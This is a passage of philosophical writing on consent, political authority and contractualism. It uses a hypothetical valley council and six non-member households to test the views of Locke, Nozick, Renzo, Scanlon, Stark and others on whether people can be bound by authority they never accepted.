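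Immanuel Kant reaches a different conclusion. As Simmons summarises him, people have a right to freedom, and many have provisional rights to property even in a state of nature, but nobody can securely enjoy these rights without a common law backed by force. Someone who stays in the state of nature next to me deprives me of security just by being there, so he has a duty to enter a civil society and obey its laws. On this view, the arguments that justify the council also justify its authority over the six, who wrong their neighbours by staying out.

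Simmons replies that 94 households can keep themselves safe without the other six. If the six announce that they have not joined and respect everyone's natural rights, they are less of a threat than a criminal member or a hostile state. A duty to live in some civil society also doesn't require a person to obey whichever one happens to surround her. Kantians have a better argument when the parties respect each other's rights but disagree about what those rights are. For example, a member and one of the six may both mean well and still disagree about where the boundary between their fields runs.

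States usually claim authority over everyone in their territory, whether or not they are members. Jesse Spafford (2023), in *Property and Legitimacy*, calls the power they claim territorial legitimacy. A ruler has it over a person if there is some territory *T* such that she must, while in *T*, do whatever the ruler commands her to do there. Consent theorists should still require consent for this power, even though it may seem less demanding than ordinary authority because she can escape the duty by leaving. Spafford imagines a monarch who says that she doesn't need anyone's consent, since she claims to rule people only while they are inside the Milky Way. Consent theorists would reject this argument, so they should also reject the authority of a council that tells the six to obey or leave the valley.

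Spafford supports this with Simmons's case of a fur trapper who lives alone, so deep inside a country that its government provides her with no protection or other benefit. Simmons thinks she has no duty to obey the country's gun laws. Spafford adds that telling her the laws apply only while she is in the territory does not give her that duty.

Simmons suggests that governments could better accommodate people like her by offering several classes of citizenship, including a status for residents who are not citizens, and by helping those who want to emigrate. They could also enforce fair rules under which unwilling residents have few political duties and fewer political benefits. In the valley, the six might pay for the water they take from the sluice, have no vote on the council, and owe it nothing on the holy day.

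### Is it enough that they ought to consent?

In *Obligation and Consent*, Hanna Pitkin (1966) reads Locke as offering a doctrine of hypothetical consent, on which people must obey a government if they ought to consent to it, whether or not they actually have. On this reading, the six owe the council obedience if it is just and does what a government should, but nobody owes it obedience if it is tyrannical, including the 94 who set it up.

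This reading explains some odd features of Locke's theory. He makes tacit consent so easy to give that a week's lodging is enough. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* quotes a critic who asks why Locke would make the whole social contract argument if everyone turns out to be "automatically obligated". If what really matters is the quality of the government, Locke did not need to be strict about what counts as consent. He also denies that people can bind themselves to obey a tyrant, which again suggests that obligation depends on the government's conduct.

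Simmons thinks Pitkin has mistaken Locke's justification of the state for his account of its legitimacy. She has to disregard the many passages in which Locke says that only a person's own consent can subject him to political power. Section 95 is especially difficult for her, because Locke says there that founding a government leaves the people who stay out as they were. If a good government had authority over everyone who ought to accept it, founding one would change their position. Locke's views about tyrants don't settle the matter, because a government's decency can be necessary for valid consent without replacing it.

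Lewis objects to the doctrine of hypothetical consent, whoever held it. He thinks it has little force as a basis for political obligation, and that consent is subjective in a way that leaves actual citizens free to dissent. The six may well have no good answer when the council asks why they won't join. On Pitkin's version, that would be enough to make them subjects, but then the word "consent" adds nothing to the claim that people should obey good governments.

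So Locke is an actual contractualist about political authority, in the relational form, though his generous idea of tacit consent often hides it.

### A law that needs no acceptance

Locke does not take the same view of natural law. If the man who burned the barn sincerely believes that the strong may do what they like to the weak, Locke still does not excuse him. Locke writes that by breaking natural law, an offender declares that he lives "by another rule than that of reason and common equity", and so makes himself dangerous to everyone. A murderer, he says, may be killed like a lion or a tiger. The man's rejection of the law therefore counts against him. Harman, by contrast, would not even say that such a person ought not to have burned the barn.

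Locke would deny that the members are imposing their own moral conception on the barn burner. In his view, natural law belongs to no party, because reason teaches it to anyone who will consult it. He says it is as plain to a rational person who studies it as the written laws of commonwealths, and possibly plainer. But in chapter 9 he explains why people still need written laws. Their interests bias them, and they are ignorant of natural law because they haven't studied it, so they tend not to accept that it binds them in their own cases. A commonwealth gives its members a settled law and a judge to deal with this, but the six have neither. When the council punishes one of them under natural law, it punishes him under its own reading of that law.

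Even careful students of Locke disagree about what natural law requires. Suppose a member has left a field idle for years, and one of the six starts grazing cattle there, believing that unused land returns to the common stock. The owner calls this theft. Miller quotes a 1992 book in which Simmons held that, for Locke, unused things belong to nobody. In later work Simmons argued that land, once acquired, remains the owner's until he deliberately gives it up. Miller doubts this, because if using land makes it property, it is hard to see why a person should keep land he has stopped using. So the man with the cattle may be wrong, but he has not quit the principles of human nature, as Locke says criminals do.

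Spafford thinks a consent theorist should go further and question ownership itself. An owner can tell people that they may walk on his land only if they wear red, and anyone who walks there then has a duty to wear red. This power is a small-scale version of territorial legitimacy. If it requires the consent of those it binds, nobody owns any land, because nobody has ever obtained everyone else's consent. Locke disagrees, since he thinks a man who gathers acorns under an oak owns them without asking the rest of mankind. He can say this only because he treats property as part of natural law, which binds people regardless of their consent. An outsider who holds Spafford's view and pulls down a fence would be punished for breaching a duty that he never accepted and that, on his own principles, he could not have had.

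A cautious Lockean could treat these cases differently. Almost every reading of natural law forbids murder and arson, so members could enforce these prohibitions against the six while taking disputes about idle fields to an arbitrator chosen by both sides. Since promises bind people in the state of nature, the six could accept an arbitrator without becoming subjects. If they refused every arbitrator, the members would have to either give up the field or enforce their own opinion about who owns it.

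Even on this cautious version, members may blame and use force against people who reject the standard by which others judge them.

### The Letter Concerning Toleration as a test

Leaving outsiders as they were would mean very little if Locke's natural law contained the whole of his religion. His *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) shows what he was prepared to leave out. According to Mark Goldie's *Locke on Religious Toleration*, the defenders of persecution whom Locke was answering held that a Christian magistrate had a duty to suppress error. They cited St Augustine, who took the words "compel them to come in" from Luke's Gospel to permit coercion.

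Locke defines a church as a voluntary society that nobody is born into. It may expel members who break its rules, but it may not touch their property. It has no jurisdiction over people who never joined, even if the ruler becomes a member. Locke imagines an Arminian and a Calvinist church in Constantinople, each convinced that the other is in error. Every church is "orthodox to itself", he writes, and no judge on earth can settle the dispute. He adds that even if everyone could see which church was right, that church would have no right to destroy the other. By this argument, proving that the holy day is God's will would not entitle the devout farmer to impose it on people outside his church.

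Locke's best-known argument is that force can't produce belief, and that God doesn't want worship from people who don't believe in it. This may not persuade the eighty, who might not care what the six believe as long as nobody ploughs. His argument about the purpose of government answers them better. People set up a commonwealth to protect their lives, liberty, health and possessions, and nobody can hand over the care of his own salvation to another. One man's damnation also doesn't injure his neighbour. The council therefore has no power to enforce the holy day as worship, even on the ten who are its members. Locke mentions a very similar case when he observes that keeping the first or the seventh day is a real part of worship for people who believe God has set it apart.

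The council might have a civil reason for the same rule. Locke says that a man who may kill his calf at home may also sacrifice it in church. But if disease had destroyed most of the country's cattle, the government could forbid all slaughter until the herds recovered, since the law would then concern the killing of calves and not their sacrifice. Similarly, the council could order a weekly day of rest because farmhands were falling ill. The ten would have to obey, even if they thought the medical evidence weak. Locke holds that private judgement does not release a person from a law made for the public good, and that if his conscience forbids him to comply, he should refuse and accept the punishment. The council would still have to explain why it chose the holy day when another day might serve as well, since Locke warns magistrates not to oppress a church "under pretence of public good".

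Locke also defends people whose religion he thinks false. In his example, a few destitute Christians arrive in a pagan country, and the inhabitants feed and house them. Once the Christians grow powerful, they threaten to drive the pagans from their land unless they convert. Locke sides with the pagans, who have kept natural law and broken none of the society's rules. So in Locke's view, people can keep natural law without being Christian.

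But Locke will not tolerate everyone. He excludes opinions contrary to the moral rules that civil society needs to survive, and sects that claim special privileges, for example by teaching that nobody has to keep promises to heretics or that a king loses his crown when their church expels him. He also excludes those who refuse to teach toleration, and churches whose members owe obedience to a foreign ruler. His example is a Muslim bound to obey the Mufti of Constantinople, though English readers would also have thought of Catholics and the pope. Finally, he excludes atheists.

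Most of these exclusions concern threats to other people's civil rights. Locke suspects that such sects ask for toleration only until they are strong enough to seize power. He might also exclude some of the eighty, if they teach that the observant may lock up everybody else's ploughs. But Locke allows the magistrate to act on what people teach before they have done anything, and some who teach that the observant should rule may never act against their neighbours. Waiting until they try to lock up the ploughs, or at least start planning to, would fit his account of punishment better.

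The exclusion of atheists is harder to defend. Locke says that promises and oaths cannot bind someone who denies God, and that removing God "though but even in thought, dissolves all". An atheist among the six who has kept his word for forty years is evidence against this. Elsewhere in the *Letter*, Locke says the magistrate has no business with speculative opinions, because they don't affect anybody's civil rights. He makes the exception because of his own view of why morality binds people. In the *Second Treatise*, people may not destroy one another partly because they are God's workmanship and property. Locke excludes the atheist for rejecting that reason, even if the atheist obeys every rule that follows from it.

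The atheist cannot escape by joining the commonwealth either, because membership depends on a promise and Locke thinks promises do not bind atheists. The atheist is therefore in a worse position than the pagans, whom Locke leaves to God and themselves. A modern Lockean can drop this exclusion, but she must then justify natural law without appealing to God, and some of the people she enforces it against may reject that justification too.

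Locke also provides no court to hear the six if the council misuses natural law. He says that a magistrate's sincere belief that a law serves the public good gives him no new right to impose it, and that when ruler and people disagree about this, only God can judge between them. Suppose the council declares that ploughing on the holy day corrupts the valley's children and so undermines civil society, and it confiscates the six's ploughs. Locke and the six would both think the council was wrong, but the six would have nobody on earth to appeal to.

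## Reasons for coercing dissenters that do not depend on their acceptance

The lack of a common court is a problem for the members too, since Locke lets the six punish members who wrong them, and they may do it badly. Suppose a shepherd among the six loses a ewe. He reads tea leaves to find the thief, decides it was a member down the lane who has never been near his flock, and sets out to take two of her sheep as punishment.

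The council would like to stop the shepherd, although he never accepted its authority. Hobbes would allow this because he thinks the shepherd is still in a condition of war with everyone. Philosophers who find that too harsh have looked for other reasons to make outsiders comply, such as the dangers outsiders create, the benefits they take, and the need for neighbours to live by the same rules.

### Nozick on risky punishment

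Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines that people in Locke's state of nature hire protective associations to defend their rights. In each area one association becomes dominant, since most people want the strongest protector. A few "independents" hire nobody and keep enforcing their own rights. Nozick wants to show that the association can become a state without violating the independents' rights. In the valley, the council is the association, the 94 member households are its clients, and the six are the independents.

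Nozick's first premise is that a person may resist a procedure for deciding guilt if it is unreliable or unfair, or if nobody has shown her that it is reliable. He supports this with a further principle. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition holds, he may not do it until he has checked that the condition holds, from the best position he can feasibly reach. Punishing a person violates her rights unless she is guilty, and tea leaves do not establish guilt. The shepherd would therefore act wrongly in punishing his neighbour even if the neighbour had stolen the ewe.

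The second premise is that people can transfer this right of resistance to an association, so the council may stop the shepherd on his neighbour's behalf. The third is that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate anyone whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. Nozick's example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. He might never have had an accident, so those who forbid him owe him enough to get about by taxi, minus what running a car would have cost him. Likewise, a shepherd who may no longer punish members cannot deter them from robbing him, so the council must protect him against them, for a reduced fee if he is poor. It need not protect him against the other five, and it should leave the six alone if they are content with how they settle quarrels among themselves.

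Stricter safeguards make a court less likely to punish an innocent person, but they also let more criminals go free, which makes her more likely to be a victim of crime. Well-meaning people weigh these risks differently, and anyone's favourite procedure will look slightly too dangerous to somebody. So Nozick holds that people must tolerate procedures roughly as safe as their own, even if they think them worse, and may forbid only much riskier ones.

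### A larger right of the same kind

For Nozick, an association has only the rights that its clients transfer to it, and putting 94 households together creates no new ones. Yet a state claims a monopoly on force. Bader explains in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state* how Nozick reconciles these claims. The six have the same right as the council to stop people from punishing unreliably, but only the strongest party can exercise that right against everybody else. If the council's trials were unreliable, the shepherd would be entitled to resist them, but he would lose the fight. The council therefore has a "de facto" monopoly on exercising a right that everyone has.

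Nozick also suggests, more tentatively, that the right to punish may belong to everyone jointly. In a passage Bader quotes, Nozick says that the dominant association would then have "the greatest entitlement" to punish, since almost everyone has authorised it to act for them. Suppose each household in the valley has one share in the right to punish a barn burner. The council acts with 94 shares, and the other six households have one each. The council's entitlement is larger than theirs, but it is the same kind of right.

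These two explanations do not always favour the same party. Bader points out that an association needs only strength to suppress other people's procedures, so one with few clients and many weapons could suppress them. The larger entitlement to punish, however, depends on how many people have signed up.

Bader denies that this means might makes right. The council's strength does not make its trials fair, and it may forbid only procedures that one can reasonably consider unfair. The shepherd could answer that the council also decides what is reasonable. Nozick concedes that two groups may each think the other's procedures dangerous, and may disagree about every procedure for settling the dispute. He regards such conflicts as part of the human condition, with or without a state.

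### What compensation can make up for

Varden (2009), in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*, argues that compensation cannot justify the last step from association to state. Suppose another of the six punishes people only after questioning witnesses and hearing the accused. If the council bans only unreliable procedures, she may go on punishing members, and the council has no monopoly over her. The council has stopped the shepherd, but Nozick says nobody has a right to punish by an unreliable procedure, so it is hard to see what the council has to compensate the shepherd for.

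If the council instead bans all private punishment, the careful woman loses her right to punish because the shepherd reads tea leaves. In return, she can use the council's court. But the council is its members' agent, so when she accuses a member, her opponent's agent chooses the procedure and decides whether she has proved her case. Varden concludes that this leaves the weaker party subject to the arbitrary choices of the stronger.

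The objection about the shepherd is the less damaging of the two. The epileptic loses something when he has to give up driving, even if he had no right to endanger others. Nozick thinks people may sometimes have a right to forbid an action only if they compensate those who can no longer do it, and the shepherd's loss of protection could be a case of this. But access to a court that the other side controls is poor compensation for the careful woman, who had done nothing dangerous. Nozick's argument works better if the council stops the shepherd and leaves her free.

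Either way, the argument allows the council only to prevent harm. Bader holds that a state that lacks its subjects' consent may enforce natural duties, such as the duty not to steal, but not laws that go beyond them. Nozick still held a similar view late in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he divided ethics into several layers and thought that a society should force people to comply with only the first, which consists of negative rights (rights that others not do certain things to you).

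### Renzo's lifeboat

Nozick lets the council stop outsiders from doing dangerous things. Renzo (2011), in *State Legitimacy and Self-Defence*, argues that staying outside is itself a danger to the neighbours. He begins with twenty people in a lifeboat far from land. Fifteen want to row. The other five refuse to help because they believe the current will carry the boat ashore before the food runs out. They are wrong, and by the time they realise it everyone will be too weak to row. The fifteen can't move the boat with the five sitting idle in it, but they could if the five were not on board.

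That last detail makes the five a threat to the others, not just people who decline to rescue them. Renzo holds that people may use necessary and proportionate force against someone who is morally responsible for an unjust threat. The five did not choose to be in the boat, but they chose not to row. If they are honestly mistaken, the others should blame them less but may still force them to row. This right doesn't depend on being in the majority, since five people who were correct about the current could force fifteen who were wrong.

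Renzo applies this to the state with two assumptions: that only a state can give people a minimally secure life, and that it can do so only with authority over everyone in its territory. It follows that people who refuse to join threaten their neighbours, however peaceful they are. Gregory Kavka argued that even morally perfect people would need a government, because they would still disagree about facts and morality, and because some good aims can be achieved only if somebody enforces cooperation. Renzo thinks libertarians should find the argument hard to resist, because many of them deny a duty to help others but accept a duty not to threaten them.

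The second assumption is doubtful for the reason Simmons gave against Kant: 94 households can keep order without the other six. Renzo answers that people need to rely on their neighbours being bound by the same rules, which they cannot do if some neighbours decide case by case whether to follow them. He adds that if he is wrong about this, and the number of people who want to stay independent (*W*) is larger than the number the state can tolerate (*N*), the state may claim authority over only *W* − *N* of them. In a boat that needed eighteen rowers, the fifteen could make the five do the work of three, either by drawing lots or by having each of the five do three fifths of one person's rowing.

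If the council could function with four independents, it could therefore claim authority over only two of the six. The six could share the cost of a tax, but a household can hardly be one-third subject to a court, so they would probably have to draw lots to decide which two are subject to it. If the council could function without any of the six, as seems likely in so small a valley, it would have no authority over any of them on this ground.

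Self-defence might also justify coercion in the other direction. Nozick asks whether someone who expects an association to endanger him may forbid others to form it. He models the problem with two people, each of whom can either stay out of associations or join one and try to keep the other from joining. In his payoff matrix, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the first person.

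| | Second person joins | Second person stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **First person joins** | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| **First person stays out** | 0, 10 | *x*, *x* |

If *x* is less than 10, each person does better by joining, whatever the other does. But if *x* is 7, the state leaves them both worse off, with 5 each instead of the 7 they would have had if both had stayed out. Renzo's argument works only if *x* is below 5, and he acknowledges that he assumes, without showing, that people need states to live securely.

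Even if Renzo is right about that, a duty to cooperate is narrower than a duty to obey. Rowing takes coordination, so the five should follow instructions about when to pull and when to rest. They would have no reason of this kind to obey an order to say grace before meals. Renzo claims to justify only a minimal state, which keeps the rule of law and protects people from coercion. The council could make the six answer to its court and perhaps help pay for it, but it would need another argument to require anything more.

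### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart proposed another argument in 1955, and John Rawls took it up in 1964. It holds that people who restrict their own freedom to cooperate in a just scheme that benefits everyone have a right to similar restraint from others who have benefited. Lecture notes from Pomona College explain that Hart based this right on equal freedom, since some people have given up part of their freedom to produce goods that everyone can enjoy, and equality is restored when the others accept the same restrictions. On this principle, the baseball player who promised nothing must still follow the umpire.

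Nozick replies with an example. You live in a neighbourhood with 364 other adults, some of whom find a public address system and decide to provide entertainment. They post a list that assigns each person one day a year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. For 138 days your neighbours do their part, and now and then you open your window to listen. Then your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to take it, because you might rather have no broadcasts at all than give up a day for them.

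A defender could limit the principle to people who gain more than they contribute. Nozick thinks this would still be unfair to someone who barely gains but has to do as much as neighbours who love the broadcasts. Someone else might want a different programme, which supporting this one would make harder to get. More generally, he argues that people may not confer benefits on others and then demand payment, so a man who throws books into people's houses for exercise cannot send them a bill.

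The man with the books has a weak claim because his neighbours only received them. According to Renzo, Simmons thinks fair play binds only people who accept benefits. They must either have tried to get the benefits and succeeded, or have taken them willingly and knowingly, which means understanding where they come from and what they require in return, and still wanting them. Someone who hears the broadcasts through a closed window has not accepted them. Opening the window looks more like acceptance, but in Nozick's example you would rather go without the broadcasts than give up a day for them. Someone who listens every evening and would gladly give up a day for them would give her neighbours fair grounds for complaint if she refused her turn.

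With this restriction the principle is much more plausible but applies to far fewer people. Renzo observes that most citizens do not seek out the state's benefits or take them willingly and knowingly. George Klosko tries to extend the principle by arguing that some goods, such as security, are so necessary for an acceptable life that we may presume everyone wants them. Renzo replies that this shows what any rational person would want, not what each person actually wants. An actual contractualist will recognise the same gap between what people accept and what they would accept.

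Fair play also needs a further premise before it can justify force. Hart thought that if you owe someone an action, he may make you do it. Nozick imagines a cautious person who promises to do something only after the other party has promised not to force her. She owes him the action, but he may not make her do it. So even if a household owes its neighbours a contribution, they still have to explain why they may seize its hay when it doesn't contribute.

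### One settled interpretation of everyone's rights

Kantians have a further argument for cases where neighbours mean well but disagree about what their rights are. Renzo attributes recent versions of it to Jeremy Waldron and Anna Stilz. Its first premise is that principles of justice often leave open exactly what they require. Two people may agree that farmers should own their land but disagree about whether ownership includes the right to leave it to one's children. John Stuart Mill, for example, denied that inheritance was part of the idea of private property.

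The second premise is that people can treat each other justly only if they follow the same version. Thomas Christiano, whom Renzo quotes, says that even two conscientious people who share basic principles will violate each other's rights if they apply those principles through different rules. So people who live side by side have a duty to accept an authority that will choose one version for everyone. Proximity also helps explain why the six should submit to this council rather than a better one across the mountains, since the members are the people the six regularly affect.

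Rawls and other natural-duty theorists draw a similar conclusion from everyone's duty to promote justice. Both arguments, unlike Nozick's, imply that the council can claim obedience even from the careful woman who never endangers anyone.

She may suspect, however, that "one settled interpretation" means the members' interpretation. Suppose she believes that her land ends at the hedge, while the member next door believes that it ends at the old ditch. Either boundary would be just, and the council, which the members elected, chooses the ditch. The need for a single boundary gives both neighbours a reason to accept a decision, but it is as good a reason for the member to accept the hedge as for her to accept the ditch.

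Varden gives the Kantian a reply. She thinks Nozick should have given up the idea of a natural right to enforce justice. If individuals have no such right, the members have none to transfer to the council, and only a public authority can enforce anyone's rights without wronging somebody. She contrasts the "bilateral" relation between an association and an outsider with an "omnilateral" relation among all citizens. To be a public authority, the council would have to act for all 100 households rather than as the agent of 94. It would presumably have to give the other six a vote and hear them in court on equal terms, and it could let an arbitrator from outside the valley decide about the hedge.

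This would make the arrangement fairer, but the six might still reject the arbitrator or the voting rule. If the households needed everyone's agreement on a procedure before using it, they might never settle anything. A Kantian therefore has to let some procedure bind people who reject it. This departs from actual contractualism, and it is most defensible where neighbours cannot both act on their own view of their rights, as with the two farmers who both claim the strip between the hedge and the ditch.

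### Quiet hours, a road tax and the ban on work

Suppose the council makes three rules for everyone in the valley. Nobody may thresh or hammer near the church for two hours on the morning of the holy day, every household must pay a tax to repair the road, and nobody may work on the holy day at all.

The Kantian argument supports the quiet hours well. One of the six has a barn beside the church, and the congregation cannot worship in peace while he uses it noisily. Both sides have a reasonable claim, and no principle of justice says exactly when the hammering should stop, so somebody has to decide. But the council should give the six the same protection if they hold their own meetings. Fair play could add support if the barn's owner relies on his neighbours to keep quiet in the evenings while his children sleep. Nozick's argument about punishment doesn't apply, and a Lockean could stop the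 noise only if it were bad enough to count as an injury.

Fair play suits the road tax better. A household has accepted the benefit if it carts its hay to market every week, knows that its neighbours mend the road, and would rather pay than do without it. A household that never wanted the road, and uses it only because it crosses the one way out of its farm, has a much better case for refusing. A toll on carts would follow this distinction more closely than an equal tax on everyone. Renzo could support a tax if the watch needed the road to reach outlying farms, since his minimal state's role includes keeping people safe. On Bader's view, the council may not take money from the six for a road they never agreed to maintain, because they have no natural duty to provide one.

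These arguments do little to support the ban on work. A farmer who ploughs on the holy day is not punishing anybody by an unreliable procedure, and she doesn't stop the valley from having a court. Her observant neighbours do restrict their own freedom, and she may enjoy the quiet, but she didn't seek it and would rather have the day's work. She does not believe she receives the benefit that matters most to them, God's favour. The households also don't need a single rule, since one can plough while the next rests.

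The eighty could try to use the Kantian argument to justify the ban by claiming a right that nobody profane the valley. The households would then disagree about their rights, and somebody would have to settle the matter. But if this were enough, people could impose any moral conception by restating it as a list of rights. A Kantian can answer that rights exist to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's, and that the devout farmer is just as free to rest when her neighbour ploughs. This answer relies on a view of what rights are for that the devout farmer may reject.

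The eighty would do better to return to the farmhands' health. An employer who works them until they fall ill may be injuring them, so the council could require even the six to give their farmhands a weekly day off. But the day off could be any day of the week, and the rule would not stop a farmer from ploughing her own field alone on the holy day.

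## Actual acceptance against reasonable acceptance

The eighty still have no good argument against Edith, the farmer who ploughs her own field alone on the holy day. For modal contractualists, whether the ban on work applies to her depends on whether she could reasonably reject it, not on whether she actually accepts it. If she could not reasonably reject it, she has misjudged her own reasons or ignored other people's, and the ban applies to her even though she refuses it.

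### Scanlon's test

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) restates the best-known version of this test, which he first published in 1982. On this version, an act is wrong if and only if, for every principle that would permit it, someone in some position would have sufficient personal reason to reject that principle, taking everyone else's personal reasons into account.

Scanlon takes a principle to be a claim about which considerations are good enough reasons for acting in a certain way in certain circumstances. A personal reason comes from how someone's own life would go if people lived by the principle. It may concern a single event, such as losing a day's hay, or a general effect, such as never being sure that one can run one's own farm. A person can reasonably reject a principle when she has sufficient reason to reject it. Scanlon compares this with belief, where a man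 who won't believe what the evidence plainly supports is unreasonable, but calling him unreasonable doesn't criticise his morals.

A devout farmer might want to reject a principle that lets anyone work quietly and alone on the holy day. She cannot object that such work is wrong, because the test is supposed to settle that. She can say that she would like to live in a valley where nobody works that day. But without the principle Edith would lose a dry day, and everybody, including the devout farmer, has reason to want control over when they work their own land. So it seems unreasonable to reject the principle, and Edith may plough. This verdict does not depend on Edith's refusal to accept the ban.

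Edith's objection is weaker in the case of the sluice. Suppose the valley needs a rota for opening the gate, several rotas would do, and ninety households already follow one of them. Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices covers cases where people need some practice to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want. If they widely accept one that is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome, it is wrong not to comply with it. Edith must therefore follow this rota, even though she would have preferred another. Other people's actual acceptance helps to bind someone who does not share it, which an actual contractualist cannot allow.

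### Scanlon's second thoughts

Scanlon somewhat regrets calling his theory "contractualism", though he has not thought of a better name. The word suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement between the people affected, whereas he thinks morality rests on facts about their reasons to accept or reject principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* notes that the word can refer broadly to any view that bases morality on contract or agreement, or narrowly to Scanlon's own theory. If Scanlon's theory does not base morality on agreement, Edith's "no" is at most evidence about her reasons.

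Scanlon has also changed how his theory weighs reasons. He used to weigh a person's reason for rejecting a principle against only the strongest reason on the other side. That made it hard to explain why a rescuer who can reach either one stranger on a rock or five on another should save the five, since none of the five has a stronger reason than the lone stranger. Scanlon now thinks this method conflicts with his idea that principles must take everyone's reasons into account. Someone who wants to reject a principle must consider all the reasons against doing so, and these add up, just as a father has more reason to go home early if both his wife and his daughter want him there.

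The change affects dissenters who are badly outnumbered. Suppose Edith's ploughing mildly upsets all eighty devout households. They still can't combine their annoyance into one large reason for rejecting the principle that lets her plough, because a reason for rejecting a principle must belong to a single person. But one of them can take the annoyance of the other 79 into account when weighing the effects of rejecting the principle. If enough small reasons can offset a large one, the number of people Edith upsets may count against her.

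Scanlon limits this by holding that reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. In his Transmitter Room example, a television company can relieve a technician's great pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a match. He doubts that anyone has to weigh the viewers' passing enjoyment against that pain, however many viewers there are. Perhaps the neighbours' annoyance is equally irrelevant to what Edith does in her own field. But Scanlon grants that relevance is broadly a moral question, and that this weakens his theory's power to explain morality. The eighty and Edith will probably disagree about relevance for much the same reasons they disagree about the holy day.

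### Why not wait for actual agreement?

In *Contractualism for Us as We Are*, Southwood calls actual agreement a "non-starter" as a basis for morality. An agreement that could make acts right or wrong would have to include everyone, and the parties would have to be rational, well informed and suitably motivated. Otherwise, morality would be arbitrary and inconsistent. But no actual agreement meets these conditions. If morality depends on one that does, nothing is wrong, and the only moral truths are trivial ones. Arson, for example, would be permissible, but only because nothing is impermissible.

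This objection is serious for anyone who wants actual agreement to support the whole of morality. It is less serious for someone who thinks only that political authority needs acceptance, because she can find moral truths elsewhere, as Locke did in natural law. For her, the parallel result is that existing states lack authority over most of the people they claim to rule, which Simmons already believes. She can also set weaker conditions on agreement than Southwood does. A farmer can sign a charter knowingly and voluntarily without being perfectly rational, and on the relational form thirty signatures can bind thirty households even if nobody consulted the rest. But she can't relax the conditions completely, because an agreement among those thirty households to dam the stream doesn't settle whether they may leave the lower farms dry.

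Some people refuse because they hope to gain by it. Suppose the sluice needs repairs that would take 200 days' work and be worth five days' work to each of the 100 households. If every household works two days, each comes out three days ahead. But suppose all 100 must agree before the repairs can start, and one farmer refuses, though he wants them as much as anyone. The repairs are worth 495 days' work to the other 99 households, who could do them without him in 200. He can therefore demand up to 295 days' labour on his own farm and still leave the others no worse off than with a broken sluice. If several households try this, the sluice may stay broken.

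On the relational form he has less to bargain with, since the others can go ahead without him, but then he gets the water without contributing. Scanlon's test easily handles his case, because his wish for a larger share is not sufficient reason to reject an equal split, given the burden his demand would place on everyone else. An actual contractualist could say that the holdout privately endorses the equal split and is only pretending to reject it. This doesn't help if acceptance means consent, because consent is an act he has not performed. The others may also be unable to tell him from a neighbour who sincerely thinks two days too many because her land barely touches the stream.

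A person who rejects a principle can harm others even if she isn't motivated by greed. Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, held that every citizen must have sufficient reason, by her own standards, to prefer a principle to having none on the matter. Scanlon objects that under this requirement, if even one person thinks certain people don't deserve help, there can be no duty to help them. Gaus defended his requirement as a way of respecting each person, and Scanlon asks about respect for the people who need the help. Gaus's test concerns people's reasons rather than their actual attitudes, but the universal form of actual contractualism also lets that one person veto the duty.

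Acceptance can be as misleading as refusal. A farmhand might have learned since childhood that days off are for landowners. When the owners propose that farmhands work all seven days, he understands what this involves, nobody threatens him, and he thinks it right. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, describes three merchants who sell the same product, although its manufacturer allows dangerous working conditions. One sells it because a gang threatens her, another because she would otherwise go out of business, and the third because she believes in free markets and sees nothing wrong with it. Only the third accepts what she is doing for its own sake. The farmhand resembles her, so ruling out threats and economic pressure would not show what is wrong with his acceptance.

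Under Scanlon's test, the farmhand could reasonably reject the rule even if it would never occur to him to do so, because working every day makes his life much worse and a day off would burden the owners comparatively little. But somebody has to judge how much a day off matters, and the judges may have grown up in the same valley. Fred D'Agostino, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a version of this the problem of ideology. A community's whole notion of justice may be corrupt, and outside critics may be relying on another community's notion that is also corrupt.

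### "No contract at all"

Ronald Dworkin made the classic objection to hypothetical agreement in an essay on Rawls, where he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In the passages that Stark quotes, Dworkin grants that he might have agreed to any number of rules if someone had asked him in advance. His reasons for agreeing may also be reasons why it is fair to enforce the rules against him now. If so, those reasons justify the enforcement, and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing to them.

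Scanlon can accept nearly all of this, since he does not think morality rests on an imaginary agreement. The objection is more troubling for theorists who think the agreement itself matters. Stark defends them by limiting what they claim. Suppose a man weeds your garden and then demands $25, because you would have agreed to pay it if he had asked. He has no right to take the money, though he would if you had actually agreed. So hypothetical consent does not license enforcement. But few people think the duty not to harm others depends on consent. A contractualist who argues that ideal people would agree to forbid such harm is giving you a reason to refrain from it, even if you never agreed to anything yourself.

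In politics, Stark separates the question of whether principles are justified from the question of whether anyone must obey them, and thinks hypothetical consent can settle only the first. She calls justified principles "legitimate", which is not what Simmons means by the word. Canada's government may be legitimate in Stark's sense, but an American at home has no duty to obey it. Showing that citizens must obey requires a further argument, such as Rawls's natural duty to support just institutions. Stark thinks the state may coerce people to follow justified rules only if they have a duty to follow them.

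Stark therefore objects when Nagel adapts Scanlon's test to politics. Scanlon's 1982 version concerned rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced general agreement". Nagel replaces the unforced agreement with enforced conformity, and Stark thinks this difference is crucial. She also rejects Nagel's and Rawls's suggestion that a society comes close to being voluntary if everyone has good reason to accept its principles. A woman whose surgeons operate against her will has not had surgery voluntarily, even if she had good reasons to have it.

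Suppose the eighty showed that Edith could not reasonably reject the ban. If Stark is right, she would then have a reason to rest, and perhaps they could blame her for ploughing, but they would need something else to justify locking up her plough. Waldron's unconscious accident victim is a poor comparison, because nobody can ask her for consent, whereas the eighty can ask Edith, and she says no. Edith's case is closer to that of the garden's owner.

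D'Agostino adds that the person who agrees in these theories is often an idealised surrogate for the person the rules are supposed to bind. It might be fair to hold Edith to what she would have said if asked, but the real Edith would have refused. D'Agostino thinks holding her to her surrogate's agreement is like holding her to a stranger's.

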